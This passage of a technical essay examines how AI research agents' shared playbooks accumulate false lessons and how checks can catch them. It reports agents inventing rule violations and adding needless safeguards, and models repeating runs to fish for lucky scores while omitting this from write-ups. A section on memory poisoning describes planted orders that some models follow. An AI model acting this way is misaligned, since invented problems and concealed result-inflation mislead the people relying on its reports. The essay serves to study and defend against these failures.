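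The example also counts only the three false recommendations. If the Strategist records changes as harmful by the same rule, it will add about three false warnings. Campaigns can produce more of these by comparing each change with the best score so far instead of a new baseline run. The best score is often partly due to luck, so a real improvement may fall short of it and enter the playbook as something that doesn't work.

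In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how much this kind of selection inflates scores. They had small Qwen2.5 models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as school mathematics. In each round, the system tested four rewrites on a fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. With a set of 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on 600 questions the loop had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setup, so most rewrites could beat the current instruction only by chance.

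Even when a change helps, selecting the best result makes its effect look too large. The Amazon paper *AutoResearch at Production Scale* tested its best book-recommendation model on 11 dates. On the best date, the model's six suggestions included the customer's next purchase 6.90% of the time, 1.82 times the rate of the hand-tuned system. The average over all the dates was 6.18%, or 1.63 times. A playbook entry that quoted only the best date would be right to recommend the method but would overstate its benefit.

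A language model that writes lessons can also read too much into a single result. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with 11 models and 256 invented tasks, each offering a choice of two tools. In the log, one tool had succeeded in 80 to 93% of several hundred runs and the other in 50 to 70%. In the latest run, the better tool failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a new session of the same model then read the lesson, the log and the latest result before choosing a tool for the next run.

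The new session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note instead. The rate varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading its lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The effect was also much larger in the half of the tasks where the log contained no statement that failures were independent. In those tasks, it was reasonable to suspect that the better tool had broken.

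The wording of the request for a lesson may be part of the cause. The standard instruction after a failure was to think about why the attempt had failed, which implies that something about the decision was wrong. Nakayashiki also tried one neutral instruction for both successes and failures, which allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, and the rate fell to 3.1%. Many debrief prompts ask a Worker what went wrong, though an unlucky run may have involved no mistake.

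### Failures that never happened

Agents occasionally make up a problem. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, gave five models records of a simple board game in which every move was legal and labelled as legal. The models could switch on any of four safeguards, including one against a "special-rule violation". None of the 60 runs switched on that safeguard when the records had no noticeable pattern, but 15 of 60 did when a square happened to come up repeatedly, and the models cited violations that hadn't happened.

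The models seem to have borrowed a rule from real board games, some of which restrict repeated positions. Other patterns, such as moves along a diagonal, never led to false reports. The error also disappeared when the instructions no longer implied that there were failures to fix, or when they stated that the list of rules was complete. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, so the error isn't common to all agents. It is also one of the easier mistakes to catch, because anyone can check that the cited move was legal.

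### Overstated scope

By the end of its language-model campaign, Opus 4.6 had written this entry about Muon: "Always 5–12% worse than AdamW (6 head-to-head tests)." Muon and AdamW are both methods of updating a model's weights during training, and AdamW is the standard one. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's campaign on the same problem, the four best models all used a hybrid of the two.

Sonnet's result doesn't prove the six tests wrong. Its best score was 0.869, much worse than the 0.758 that Opus 4.6 reached with AdamW and slightly worse than some of Opus 4.6's Muon runs. Hogan and colleagues don't report testing Sonnet's network with AdamW alone, which might have done better still. Muon also lost all six tests. If the two methods were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 64.

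The entry is wrong to say "always". Six tests in one campaign can't cover every network, setting and mixture of methods, and Sonnet found a combination worth keeping that Opus 4.6 had not tried. A Strategist that took the entry literally would have cancelled that combination before its first run.

Muon's poor results may also have a narrower cause. One of Opus 4.6's 16-layer networks scored 0.782 while processing 141,000 tokens a second. Muon versions with the same depth and width scored between 0.828 and 0.862, but they processed only 50,000 to 114,000 tokens a second, so they trained on less text in their twenty minutes. Muon may have lost partly because it ran slowly, or because other jobs were using the processors. It might have won if the runs had been limited by amount of text instead of time. An entry such as "Muon was 5–12% worse than AdamW in six 20-minute runs, and slower" would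 keep the evidence and leave that question open.

Other agents have drawn rules from even less evidence. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to find GitLab repositories with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A". The component that wrote the lessons had access to this answer, and it advised returning "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. That advice is sound, but it doesn't explain how to check whether any repository passes. On three related tasks, the agent read the lesson and answered "N/A" although suitable repositories existed. It failed all eight attempts at each task.

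A later version hid the correct answer from the lesson writer and left out successes that came from luck. The new lesson told the agent to open its list of projects, sort them by stars and check the numbers, and all eight attempts at each of the three tasks succeeded. Both changes were made at once, so it isn't certain which one helped. But the old lesson recorded an outcome without the steps that would establish it, a flaw that also occurs in research playbooks.

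A lesson can also be good advice for a different environment. Ye and colleagues' agents could only use a web browser, but the model wrote their lessons without that information. The lessons repeatedly recommended APIs, which let a program request data directly, and advised asking the user for confirmation when no user was there to reply. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) finds that some harmful lessons don't need to be deleted, because narrowing their scope makes them safe and keeps their useful content.

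### Broken implementations of good ideas

An experiment tests both an idea and the code that implements it. When the code is at fault, the log still shows a failed experiment under the name of the idea, so a Strategist could wrongly blame the idea. In AlphaLab's kernel campaign, more than 45% of the early experiments failed because the harness passed inputs to each kernel by name, while the Workers had written kernels that expected them in a fixed order. The Supervisor diagnosed the mismatch and added a note about it, and the error rate fell below 10% within three experiments.

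None of those failures was evidence for or against the kernels' techniques. But if the Supervisor had taken longer to find the mismatch, the Strategist could have ruled out several good techniques, because its rule was to give up on a technique after two failures.

Repeated failures with the same cause can also be mistaken for independent evidence against an idea. In one run at Amazon, 11 consecutive experiments failed because they produced ten times the usual amount of output and the evaluator couldn't process it within its 600-second limit. Together, they amount to a single observation about the evaluator's time limit rather than 11 pieces of evidence against the idea being tested.

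The clearest case of an agent discovering such a mistake comes from outside research campaigns. In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 spent thirty hours in a simulated island world, with text files as their only memory between hourly sessions. One agent recorded as fact that a certain rock could not be placed, although its attempt had shown only that the rock couldn't be placed in that way. It later tried again from a greater height and succeeded.

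An agent may never make that second attempt, so it should record the first one carefully. A crash, a run that ends within seconds, or a score as poor as the TCN's in the traffic campaign suggests broken code. In Sonnet 4.6's language-model campaign, 49 of 76 experiments either failed to train, often within ten seconds, or gave meaningless scores. Such a run supports at most an entry like "not yet tested: crashed at launch".

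### Software that changes

Some entries are true when an agent writes them and become false later. In GPT-5.2's electricity campaign, 55% of the experiments failed, largely because the model's training knowledge of PyTorch was out of date and the Workers used features that version 2.9.1 no longer had. The Supervisor added notes about the missing features and their replacements, and later experiments avoided those errors.

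But the notes will go out of date, just as the knowledge they corrected did. So will other instructions in AlphaLab, such as the one telling Workers never to turn on PyTorch's deterministic mode because many operations don't support it and will crash. A later release may add that support. If an entry names the version it applies to, readers can see when to doubt it, which they can't do if it only says "never".

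A temporary fault can leave a permanent entry in a playbook. In Ye and colleagues' tests, a map website sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere and ignores roads. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, and the agent stored the method as a strategy without noting that the map had been down, then kept using it in later tasks.

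### Text planted by outsiders

Agents also read claims that didn't come from the campaign's experiments. In a representative AlphaLab campaign, web searches made up about 8% of all tool calls, mostly during exploration. The Explorer's notes go to the Strategist at every turn, so a claim from a web page can influence the whole campaign before anyone has tested it. Most such claims are honest, though they may be wrong or apply to different hardware. But someone could also write a page to mislead agents.

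Researchers call attacks that corrupt an agent's memory "memory poisoning." Nakayashiki cites work from 2024 to 2026 in which attackers either inserted false records or instructions into an agent's memory or supplied correct examples that led the agent to adopt an overly general rule. The second method is harder to detect because each example passes inspection and the agent writes the false entry itself.

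Nakayashiki's experiment gives some idea of how models respond once a planted instruction is in memory. In one condition, memory contained an order to use the worse tool every time, with no reason given. On average, this raised the share of wrong choices by 13.7 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max accounted for most of the increase, with rises of more than 50 points each. The order had little effect on seven of the 11 models. The experiment put the order directly into memory, so it doesn't show how often text from a web page would end up there.

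A model that resists planted orders can still be misled by its own mistakes. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost always ignored the planted order, but after a chance failure each chose the worse tool more than 10% of the time because of a lesson it had written itself. A laboratory that tests its agents only with planted instructions could therefore wrongly conclude that their memory is safe. Requiring each entry to cite by number the experiment that supports it helps with both problems, because a planted order has no supporting experiment and a lesson drawn from bad luck has only one.

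## How a false entry spreads and survives updates

A false entry does little harm if the next few experiments expose it. But they may not expose it, because the entry influences which experiments the Strategist chooses and how the Workers interpret them. Debriefs from those experiments feed into the next version of the playbook, so one error can lead to others.

### How an entry shapes its own evidence

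Suppose a playbook wrongly states that wide networks do best on the language-model problem. The Strategist reads this and proposes five wide networks. One of them sets a new best score, which might have happened with any five reasonable networks, but the Worker that analyses the result attributes it to the width. The Strategist now has another result that seems to support the entry, although nobody has compared a wide network with a narrow one.

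The entry also affects how agents explain results that don't fit it. In AlphaLab, every Worker has the playbook in its prompt, including the one that writes the debrief. That Worker may blame a wide network's bad score on the learning rate, or a narrow network's good score on noise. Either explanation could be right, but the Strategist receives it as a new finding and can't easily tell how much of it came from the playbook.

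False warnings last longer than false recommendations because agents that follow a false recommendation run an experiment that may show it to be wrong, while agents that follow a false warning skip the experiment. In the traffic campaign, GPT-5.2's Strategist added its entry against TCNs after one scored poorly, and cancelled those still in the queue, so later debriefs had no new TCN results that could contradict the entry.

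AlphaLab's safeguards don't cover this case. Its Supervisor steps in when more than 40% of recent experiments fail, but experiments that are never run don't count toward that rate. Hogan and colleagues list premature convergence of the playbook among the system's main limitations and recommend explicit "diversity budgets", which presumably reserve some experiments for methods outside the current favourites.

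Removing the playbook wouldn't end this kind of feedback. On the traffic problem, the simple loop did slightly worse than a single call to the same model. Hogan and colleagues suggest this happened because each change had to build on the last, so a poor start limited everything that followed.

### A small model of the false share

A simple model shows how much correction matters. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not measurements. The playbook stays the same length, and in each round the Strategist replaces a share *a* of its entries. A new entry is false with probability *e* + *cf*, where *f* is the share of entries that are false at the time. The constant *e* is the error rate when the whole playbook is correct, and *c* is the strength with which existing errors lead to new ones. Agents also find and correct a share *r* of the false entries in each round. The false share in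 the next round is then

*f*′ = *f* − *af* + *a*(*e* + *cf*) − *rf*

It stops changing when *f*′ equals *f*, which gives

*f* = *ae* / (*a*(1 − *c*) + *r*)

With *a* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.05, the Strategist replaces a tenth of the entries each round and would get one in twenty of the replacements wrong even if the playbook were perfect. The table shows the share of false entries that the playbook eventually reaches.

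| Influence of existing errors | No correction | 1% of false entries corrected per round | 10% corrected per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*c* = 0) | 5% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Moderate (*c* = 0.5) | 10% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| Strong (*c* = 0.9) | 50% | 25% | 4.5% |

With strong influence and no correction, half the playbook ends up false, even though the Strategist makes few mistakes of its own. Without correction, the formula reduces to *e* / (1 − *c*), so replacing entries faster only brings the playbook to the same false share sooner. Halving *e* through more careful writing would lower the false share from 50% to 25%, and so would correcting just 1% of the false entries in each round.

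The rise to 50% is slow. A playbook that starts with 5% of its entries false would have about 9% false after ten rounds and 34% after a hundred. An AlphaLab campaign that analyses all 50 experiments has ten Strategist turns, so a campaign that short may end before the feedback does much damage. The risk is greater for a team that passes its playbook from one campaign to the next.

Untested warnings raise the share of false entries across the whole playbook. Suppose half of the entries are warnings that nobody tests, while agents correct 10% of the other false entries in each round. With strong influence, the false share then settles at about 12% instead of 4.5%. About 15% of the warnings are false, and so are 8% of the other entries, because the false warnings mislead the agents that write those entries.

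Nobody has measured *c* or *r* for a research playbook, and the model gives every entry equal influence, which would not be true of any real playbook. But several controlled studies have tested parts of the process.

### Agents copy what they find in memory

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, one predicted the path a car should take, and one classified attacks on networked devices. For each new task, the agent retrieved one to four similar tasks from its memory and used their stored outputs as examples. The more the new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this **experience-following**. It helps when the stored output is right, but an agent that retrieves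 a wrong output tends to repeat the error and may then store it again.

The study compared four rules for adding to the memory. The first kept a fixed set of 100 to 180 examples. These were correct examples for the hospital and driving agents, while GPT-4o wrote the ones for the third agent. The other three rules started with the same examples and added the agent's own outputs.

| Rule for adding outputs | Hospital records, % correct | Driving, % successful | Network attacks, % correct |
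|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add what matches the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

On two of the three tasks, an agent that stored everything did clearly worse than one that stored nothing new. The hospital agent answered fewer questions correctly with more than 2,400 records than it had with 100. On the network attack task, storing everything made almost no difference.

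Xiong and colleagues tested whether the errors in memory were responsible by repeating the driving test with the same retrieved examples, but with the correct paths in place of the agent's stored ones. Performance improved immediately. The gap between the two versions widened over the run when the agent had stored everything, or whatever a language model approved, but gradually closed when it had stored only outputs close to the right answer. This is good evidence of error propagation, since only the accuracy of the examples differed.

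Deleting bad records helped only when the agent could recognise them. One rule removed a record once the agent had used it several times with poor results. When those results were judged against the right answers, accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged them instead, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because the rule sometimes removed useful examples. In the small model, this means a poor judge can remove true entries along with false ones.

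Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied the same loop using a single fact. They invented a company and gave it a financial figure, then made a false version by changing one digit. The memory began with ten records, nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, a model received eight records chosen at random, answered a question about the figure, and added its answer to the memory, from which nothing was deleted. The prompt contained no warning that some records might be wrong.

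In 173 of 220 runs across five modest-sized models, most of the final records were false. In several runs, the false share exceeded 0.99, close to the maximum possible because the one true record could never be removed. The model wrote every record after the initial set itself, with no attacker involved. But Chen and colleagues had planted the first nine false records, so the result doesn't show that a mostly correct memory would also become mostly false. A separate test began with one false record in ten, plus 90 irrelevant records, and just over half of its runs still ended with mostly false records.

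Only about 4% of the 220 runs ended with a false share between 31% and 51%, so an average across runs describes hardly any of them. In the two most extreme of Gemma 3 27B's 44 runs, the model received seven false records out of eight at the first step. In one run, it gave the true answer and went on to do so 148 times in 150, which brought the false share down to 7%. In the other, it gave the false answer and wrote that 146 times.

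The timing of corrections mattered for the same reason. Chen and colleagues tried adding 15 true records at different points in a run:

| When the true records arrived | Share of runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Evenly throughout | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

These percentages come from only 15 runs each, but the ranking was the same with 220 runs. Increasing the number to 45 didn't help if they all came late, whereas 45 at the start cut the share to 7%. A campaign's first few entries therefore deserve more checking than its last ones.

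Chen and colleagues tried admitting only answers that agreed with the majority of existing records, but this consistency check made the problem worse. Once most of the records were false, it accepted the false answer and rejected the correct one. A Strategist that trusts a debrief more when it agrees with the playbook could make the same mistake.

Prior knowledge gave the models some protection. In another test, the false records named the wrong capital for real places. When all eight retrieved records were false, the models copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. For the invented company, they copied it every time. The false version also took over in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model. A new experimental finding resembles the invented company because the model can't have learned it in training.

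### Errors that return after deletion

Deleting an entry stops agents from reading it, but the experiments it influenced remain. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes two ways for an error to continue. In **propagation**, an agent reads a false lesson and acts on it. In **reproduction**, those actions are recorded, and a later agent derives the same false lesson from the record, even if it never saw the original.

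If a laboratory deletes the entry about wide networks, its log still contains many runs with wide networks, few with narrow ones, and debriefs that attribute the best scores to width. An agent that summarises this log may well write the entry again. To prevent that, the laboratory has to run the missing comparison or mark the old debriefs as unreliable.

Wang and colleagues describe the risk as a product of three probabilities:

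chance of keeping a reproduced error = *q* × *α* × *η*

Here *q* is the chance that the records behind a new lesson include some written under a flawed lesson, *α* is the chance that the new lesson is then flawed too, and *η* is the chance that the system keeps it. If these were 50%, 40% and 50%, one update in ten would add a flawed lesson in this way. None would if any of the three were zero. Excluding the affected records makes *q* zero, and rejecting every flawed lesson makes *η* zero.

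Wang and colleagues had agents do household tasks, shop online and carry out simple science experiments in text-based simulations. After each of ten rounds of learning, they tested the agents on new tasks with the memory frozen. In one comparison, the agents wrote guidance for each task from the records of earlier tasks, then either discarded it after the task or stored it for later use.

| Model and task | Guidance discarded, % successful | Guidance stored, % successful |
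|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Storing the guidance hurt in all four cases, though much less for Qwen. Averaged over three models and three kinds of task, agents that kept only the records of earlier attempts succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% for agents that kept only written lessons and 49.3% for agents that kept both. The best system, which kept the records and wrote new guidance whenever it seemed useful, succeeded 59.9% of the time.

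Playbooks store conclusions, and these results are a serious argument against doing so, but they don't show that reproduction caused the losses. Stored guidance may also have been too specific to its original task or have crowded out better examples. Wang and colleagues found that flawed lessons tended to have flawed predecessors, but they present this only as an association. They also labeled lessons flawed if they were associated with later failures, so a lesson could get that label because it came up in difficult tasks.

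Writing fresh guidance each time would not fully remove the influence of earlier guidance in a research campaign, because the agent would still work from a log that the earlier guidance had shaped. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this indirect influence.

### Rewriting and accumulating entries

A Strategist that rewrites the whole playbook can correct every line, but it may copy most of them. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) followed the claims in one agent's memory as it rewrote a short summary after each action. One summary placed the agent in a bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. In the next summary, it corrected the room but not the pot's contents.

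The claim about the pot survived several more rewrites, even though the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. The claim then became vague and finally disappeared, but the agent never stated that it had been wrong. The claim about the room was corrected and then became false again. Choi and colleagues chose this episode afterwards, and the agent ran on a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, so the episode shows what can happen but not how often. It does show that a recent rewrite doesn't guarantee that anyone has reconsidered a particular line.

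The episode also gives a reason to save old versions of a playbook. If an entry disappears without explanation, its removal could be a correction or an accident, and the latest version alone doesn't show which. If an agent records why it removed a claim, later agents are less likely to add it back.

Keeping every entry is also risky. *Hippo* tested GPT-5.6 Sol with different kinds of memory on 450 programming tasks in a fixed order. At intervals, the test measured each version's success on the first 50 tasks and on 50 unseen tasks. The agent could not learn from these checks.

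Two of the memories mainly accumulated entries. Agent Workflow Memory stores routines that an agent can reuse, and ReasoningBank stores strategies drawn from earlier attempts. By task 400, Agent Workflow Memory held 270 entries and ReasoningBank held 665. Both helped at first but later performed worse than the version with no memory on both sets of tasks, and this happened sooner on the unseen tasks.

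Hippo's memory merges overlapping entries, records when each one applies, and deletes those it replaces. At task 400 it held 83 entries and solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, at least 22 percentage points more than either accumulating memory. A version of Hippo that only added entries scored 14 points lower than the full system on the early tasks and 16 points lower on the unseen ones.

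False lessons may have caused the decline by misleading the agent, or the growing number of entries may have made useful ones harder to retrieve. *Hippo* suggests both explanations without separating them. Retrieval would be less of a problem for a short playbook that goes into every prompt in full.

Giving the agent more freedom to rewrite entries did not solve the problem. On web-browsing tasks with the same model, the agent succeeded 54.6% of the time when it repeatedly edited and merged entries, compared with 64.2% without memory. The success rate was 70.1% when it only added entries and 72.9% when it added and deleted whole entries. Each edit to an existing entry can drop a condition or introduce a mistake.

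### How closely these tasks resemble research

Hippo's programming tasks are probably the closest to a research campaign. They are difficult, the agent writes and runs code, and the model is recent. But a lesson from one software project may be useless for the next, while all the experiments in a campaign share one objective. Wang and colleagues' tasks are much simpler, but their agents derive general lessons from records of what happened, as a Strategist does from debriefs.

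The hospital, driving and network agents copied old outputs for similar cases, which is more like reusing an earlier experiment's code than following a written finding. Choi and colleagues' agent rewrote its memory in full, as AlphaLab's Strategist does, but the claims in that memory were about rooms and pots. Chen and colleagues' test is the least like research, because the model could consult only its memory. A Worker, by contrast, can train another network and get a score that doesn't depend on the playbook.

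The memory that Chen and colleagues studied also differs from most playbooks because it never loses a record. In their runs, the share of false records went to one extreme or the other. They point out that when new records can replace old ones, this share can settle at a steady level, as in the small model above. An append-only list of findings, such as Engram's Digest, is closer to their case than a playbook that the Strategist revises.

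Research has an advantage over most of these tasks because an evaluation harness scores every experiment automatically. But the harness scores the program, not the explanation in the debrief. Xiong and colleagues let the agent keep only outputs that matched an answer key, and no such key exists for a sentence like "TCN is not competitive".

The studies may also understate the danger of a false lesson, because in none of them did the memory determine which task came next, so a false lesson couldn't remove the task that would have exposed it. A Strategist acting on a false lesson can cancel the experiment that would disprove it. A direct test would plant a false warning in some campaigns but not others, then count how many experiments pass before an agent tries the method it warns against.

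### How AlphaLab corrected two mistakes

AlphaLab's Strategists corrected some of their own mistakes. For example, Opus 4.6 withdrew its early advice to use 20 layers after such networks did badly. Because the advice was a recommendation, following it produced the runs that refuted it. The harness scored those runs without reference to the playbook, and the Strategist had both the scores and its own advice in its prompt when it next revised the playbook.

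The Strategist also kept testing depth after it changed its view. According to a comment in the code for experiment 33, the reason for that run was that 12 layers had beaten 16, so 10 might beat 12. The 10-layer network became the best of the campaign.

GPT-5.2's Strategist corrected a different kind of mistake when it found that the leaderboard mixed quick trial runs with full ones. It could detect this without relying on any earlier entry because the trial scores were no better than random guessing. AlphaLab's Reporter may have helped. After every 15 analysed experiments, this agent writes a summary and lists suspicious scores and experiments that have had only a trial run. Such a list would be more useful on the traffic problem, where trial scores can look ordinary.

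In both cases, the evidence came from outside the playbook and reached an agent that was free to change it. Such evidence is less likely to turn up when the false entry is a warning. Opus 4.6 replaced its advice about 20 layers with a warning against 14 or more. If that limit was too strict, the Strategist was unlikely to find out during the rest of the campaign, because it had little reason to train another deep network.

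## Checking entries before and after they are written

Agents that obey a false warning in the playbook never run the experiment that would refute it, so a campaign can't rely on them to find such errors by chance and needs deliberate checks. The table lists these checks in the order they apply.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review and test the harness | Leaked data, wrong formulas | A test too small to rank methods; later damage to the code | About 40 minutes in the traffic campaign |
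| Analyse results without the hypothesis | Explanations bent to fit the playbook | Faulty scores | At least one more model call per experiment |
| Record the evidence for each entry | Single runs, gains smaller than the noise, missing conditions | A wrong explanation of a real effect | Longer entries |
| Compare figures with the log | Invented or miscopied numbers | A false claim that cites a true number | A short program |
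| Retest influential entries | False warnings, lucky wins | Entries that nobody chose to test | One or more experiments per entry |
| Expire entries when software changes | Outdated warnings | Research findings that no longer hold | Very little |
| Ask a person to review | Mistakes that all the agents share | Errors outside the documents the person reads | A researcher's time |

### Testing the harness before the campaign

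If the scores are wrong, every entry drawn from them is suspect, and later checks that use the same scores will be unreliable too. AlphaLab therefore has its Critic and Tester check the Builder's harness before the first experiment.

The most useful tests have an answer that someone can work out without the harness. For traffic, the Tester calculated forecast errors by hand for a few numbers and compared them with the harness's figures. It also confirmed that a simple seasonal forecast gave the expected output. Someone building a harness for language models could similarly confirm that assigning equal probability to all 256 byte values scores 8 bits per byte.

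The Critic shares no context with the Builder because an agent that has just written a function has the function's intended purpose in its context and may read that purpose into the code. The Critic has to work from the code itself. But if both agents run on the same model, they share the same knowledge gaps. A second copy of GPT-5.2 would have had no more information about PyTorch 2.9.1 than the copies that wrote outdated code in the electricity campaign, so it may help to use a different model as the Critic.

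Hogan and colleagues found that five to ten rounds were enough to resolve every substantive problem. After that, the Critic's complaints are mostly about style, and each unnecessary edit gives the Builder another chance to break something. The loop therefore stops after a fixed number of rounds even if some tests still fail, in which case a person should read the open issues before the campaign starts.

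A campaign on exchange rates, also with GPT-5.2, shows the value and limits of this review. The agents had to forecast eight synthetic currency series 30 business days ahead and trade on the forecasts. The Critic noticed that one input, a rolling measure of volatility, used the current day's closing price, which wouldn't be available when the model made its forecast. The Builder fixed this, and the loop finished after three rounds.

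The corrected harness still couldn't rank the methods. It scored them by Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the variability of returns, calculated from only five trades in each currency. The top experiment scored 4.21, while simple baselines scored about 0.17 and 22 of the 29 valid experiments scored below zero. In their debriefs, the Workers rightly called the top two results unreliable. Nothing in the Critic's or Tester's job would have stopped the campaign, because they were looking for errors in the code and the problem was too little data.

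Before the campaign begins, researchers can check whether the test is too noisy by scoring one simple baseline on several stretches of data and with several random seeds. If the baseline's score varies by more than the improvements they hope to find, the test needs more data.

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes research from an idea to a finished paper. The system reports all its scores through a read-only harness, so an experiment's code can't change how its results are measured. It cuts off the network while experiments run so they can't download ready-made results. Before a run starts, it checks the code for scores typed in by hand and for ablations in which both versions are the same program.

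### Analysing results without the hypothesis

An AlphaLab Worker that has read the playbook may explain a result in whatever way suits the existing entries. ADE, the system in Ding, Shen and colleagues' *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (October 2026), avoids this by giving the analysis to an agent that doesn't know what the experiment was meant to show. ADE's agents look for better ways to select a language model's training data, order it, or reward the model's answers, while the model, the training procedure and the evaluation stay fixed.

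One experiment passes through five steps:

1. A Coordinator writes a plan that contains a hypothesis, the results it expects, and the conditions under which it would reject the hypothesis. The plan also cites the earlier findings behind it.
2. A Builder turns the plan into code, and the system trains and scores the model.
3. An Analyzer studies the scores, the code and the training records. It doesn't receive the plan, the hypothesis or the memory.
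4. A Plan Summarizer compares this analysis with the plan and updates the plan's own memory, including contradictions and open questions.
5. A Run Summarizer adds the findings to the shared memory. Each finding keeps its source experiments, its scope and its status.

Writing the rejection conditions first makes it harder for an agent to redefine success after seeing the scores. An agent that wants to change the hypothesis has to start a new plan. The control program also records separately whether the code implemented the plan and whether the score beat the comparison, which helps keep a broken implementation from counting against a good idea. Drafts and trial runs never enter the rankings or the memory, a rule that would have prevented the mixed leaderboard in AlphaLab.

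Hiding the hypothesis from the Analyzer is only a partial safeguard. The Analyzer can still see the code and may guess what it was meant to test, and the Plan Summarizer knows the hypothesis when it interprets the analysis. Hiding the hypothesis also wouldn't stop a faulty score from misleading them both.

Ding and colleagues compared ADE's data selections with random ones. Each score below is the percentage of problems the trained model solved in at least one of several attempts. The agents could see scores on the search test but never on the held-out tests.

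| Subject and test | Random selection | ADE, sequential research | ADE, parallel research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, search test | 43.3 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| Mathematics, average of four held-out tests | 59.7 | 65.6 | 63.7 |
| Programming, search test | 39.9 | 45.8 | 48.1 |
| Programming, average of four held-out tests | 32.4 | 33.5 | 35.1 |

The gains carried over to problems not used in the search, but were less than half as large there in both subjects. The mathematics test used in the search has only 30 problems, so the gain on it is four more problems solved.

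Full ADE also beat the best alternative ways of organising the research and its feedback, by 6.7 points (two problems out of 30) on the search test and 2.6 points on the held-out average. These margins are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the uninformed Analyzer contributed.

The held-out tests also showed that one finding would have made a poor playbook entry. In a separate task, ADE's parallel version designed a reward that scored 52.4% on the search test, compared with 49.0% for a plain reward. On MATH-500, a held-out set of mathematics problems, the designed reward scored 42.0% and the plain reward 46.8%. The agents can't discover such a reversal themselves, because ADE keeps held-out scores out of its memory so that they remain a fair test. The scope of each finding in memory should therefore include the fact that it comes from the search test.

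### What an entry should record

An entry needs a claim, its source experiments, the number of repeats, the size of the effect relative to the usual noise, the claim's scope, and a result that would refute it. The number of repeats matters because the result of a single comparison is often due to luck. A program should fill in the source experiments, number of repeats, and effect size from the log, because the agent that writes the entry may leave out inconvenient runs.

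*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes two models that did this. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training a language model. When they made little progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

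Both models noted in their transcripts that the repeats would inflate their results. Asking them to check their write-ups more carefully might not have helped, since they already had the information missing from the write-ups. A count from the log would have revealed the repeats immediately.

AutoResearchClaw has a check that would suit a playbook well. During the experiments, the system saves every score in a registry, along with averages and standard deviations. After an agent drafts a paper, a program extracts each number from the text and looks for it in the registry under the same experimental condition. If a number in the abstract or results has no match, the system rejects the draft. The writing agent can read the registry but can't change it. A similar program could reject any playbook entry with a number that isn't in the log.

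AutoResearchClaw also looks up every reference in public databases and removes those that appear invented. For playbook entries from web searches, the same lookup would confirm that the source exists, but the finding would still need to be tested in an experiment on the campaign's own setup.

Checking an entry's numbers against the results doesn't test its explanation. In the debrief on Opus 4.6's best language model, the Worker attributed the improvement to faster training steps. But the published results list 163,000 tokens a second for that network and 168,000 for the slightly worse one it replaced. The explanation could still be right if, for example, other jobs affected the speeds. Until someone checks, the playbook should record the score without the explanation.

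Full records would make the playbook several times longer. One solution is to keep the records in a separate file and give agents a short version of each entry, with the number of its full record. The short version must still state the entry's scope, because an agent may never open the full record.

### Retesting influential entries

A campaign can't retest every entry, so it should start with those that will affect the most experiments. Suppose an entry has a 20% chance of being false and will determine the next 15 experiments. On average, three of those experiments would be based on a false claim, so a retest that takes one experiment is worthwhile. If the entry affected only two experiments, the expected loss would be 0.4 experiments, and a retest would probably use more experiments than it saved. For a warning, the count should include the experiments that agents would have run without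 it.

This is a rough guide, because one retest can also give the wrong answer, and a false warning may steer the campaign away from a method much better than any it has tried. It does show why retests should come early in a campaign, when an entry can still affect many decisions.

AlphaLab's instructions discourage retesting late in a campaign. Once 20 experiments remain, the Strategist is supposed to concentrate on promising directions, and a method with a warning against it doesn't look promising. It makes sense to reserve a few experiments, perhaps five out of 50, for retests. The Worker that analyses a retest shouldn't see the entry being retested.

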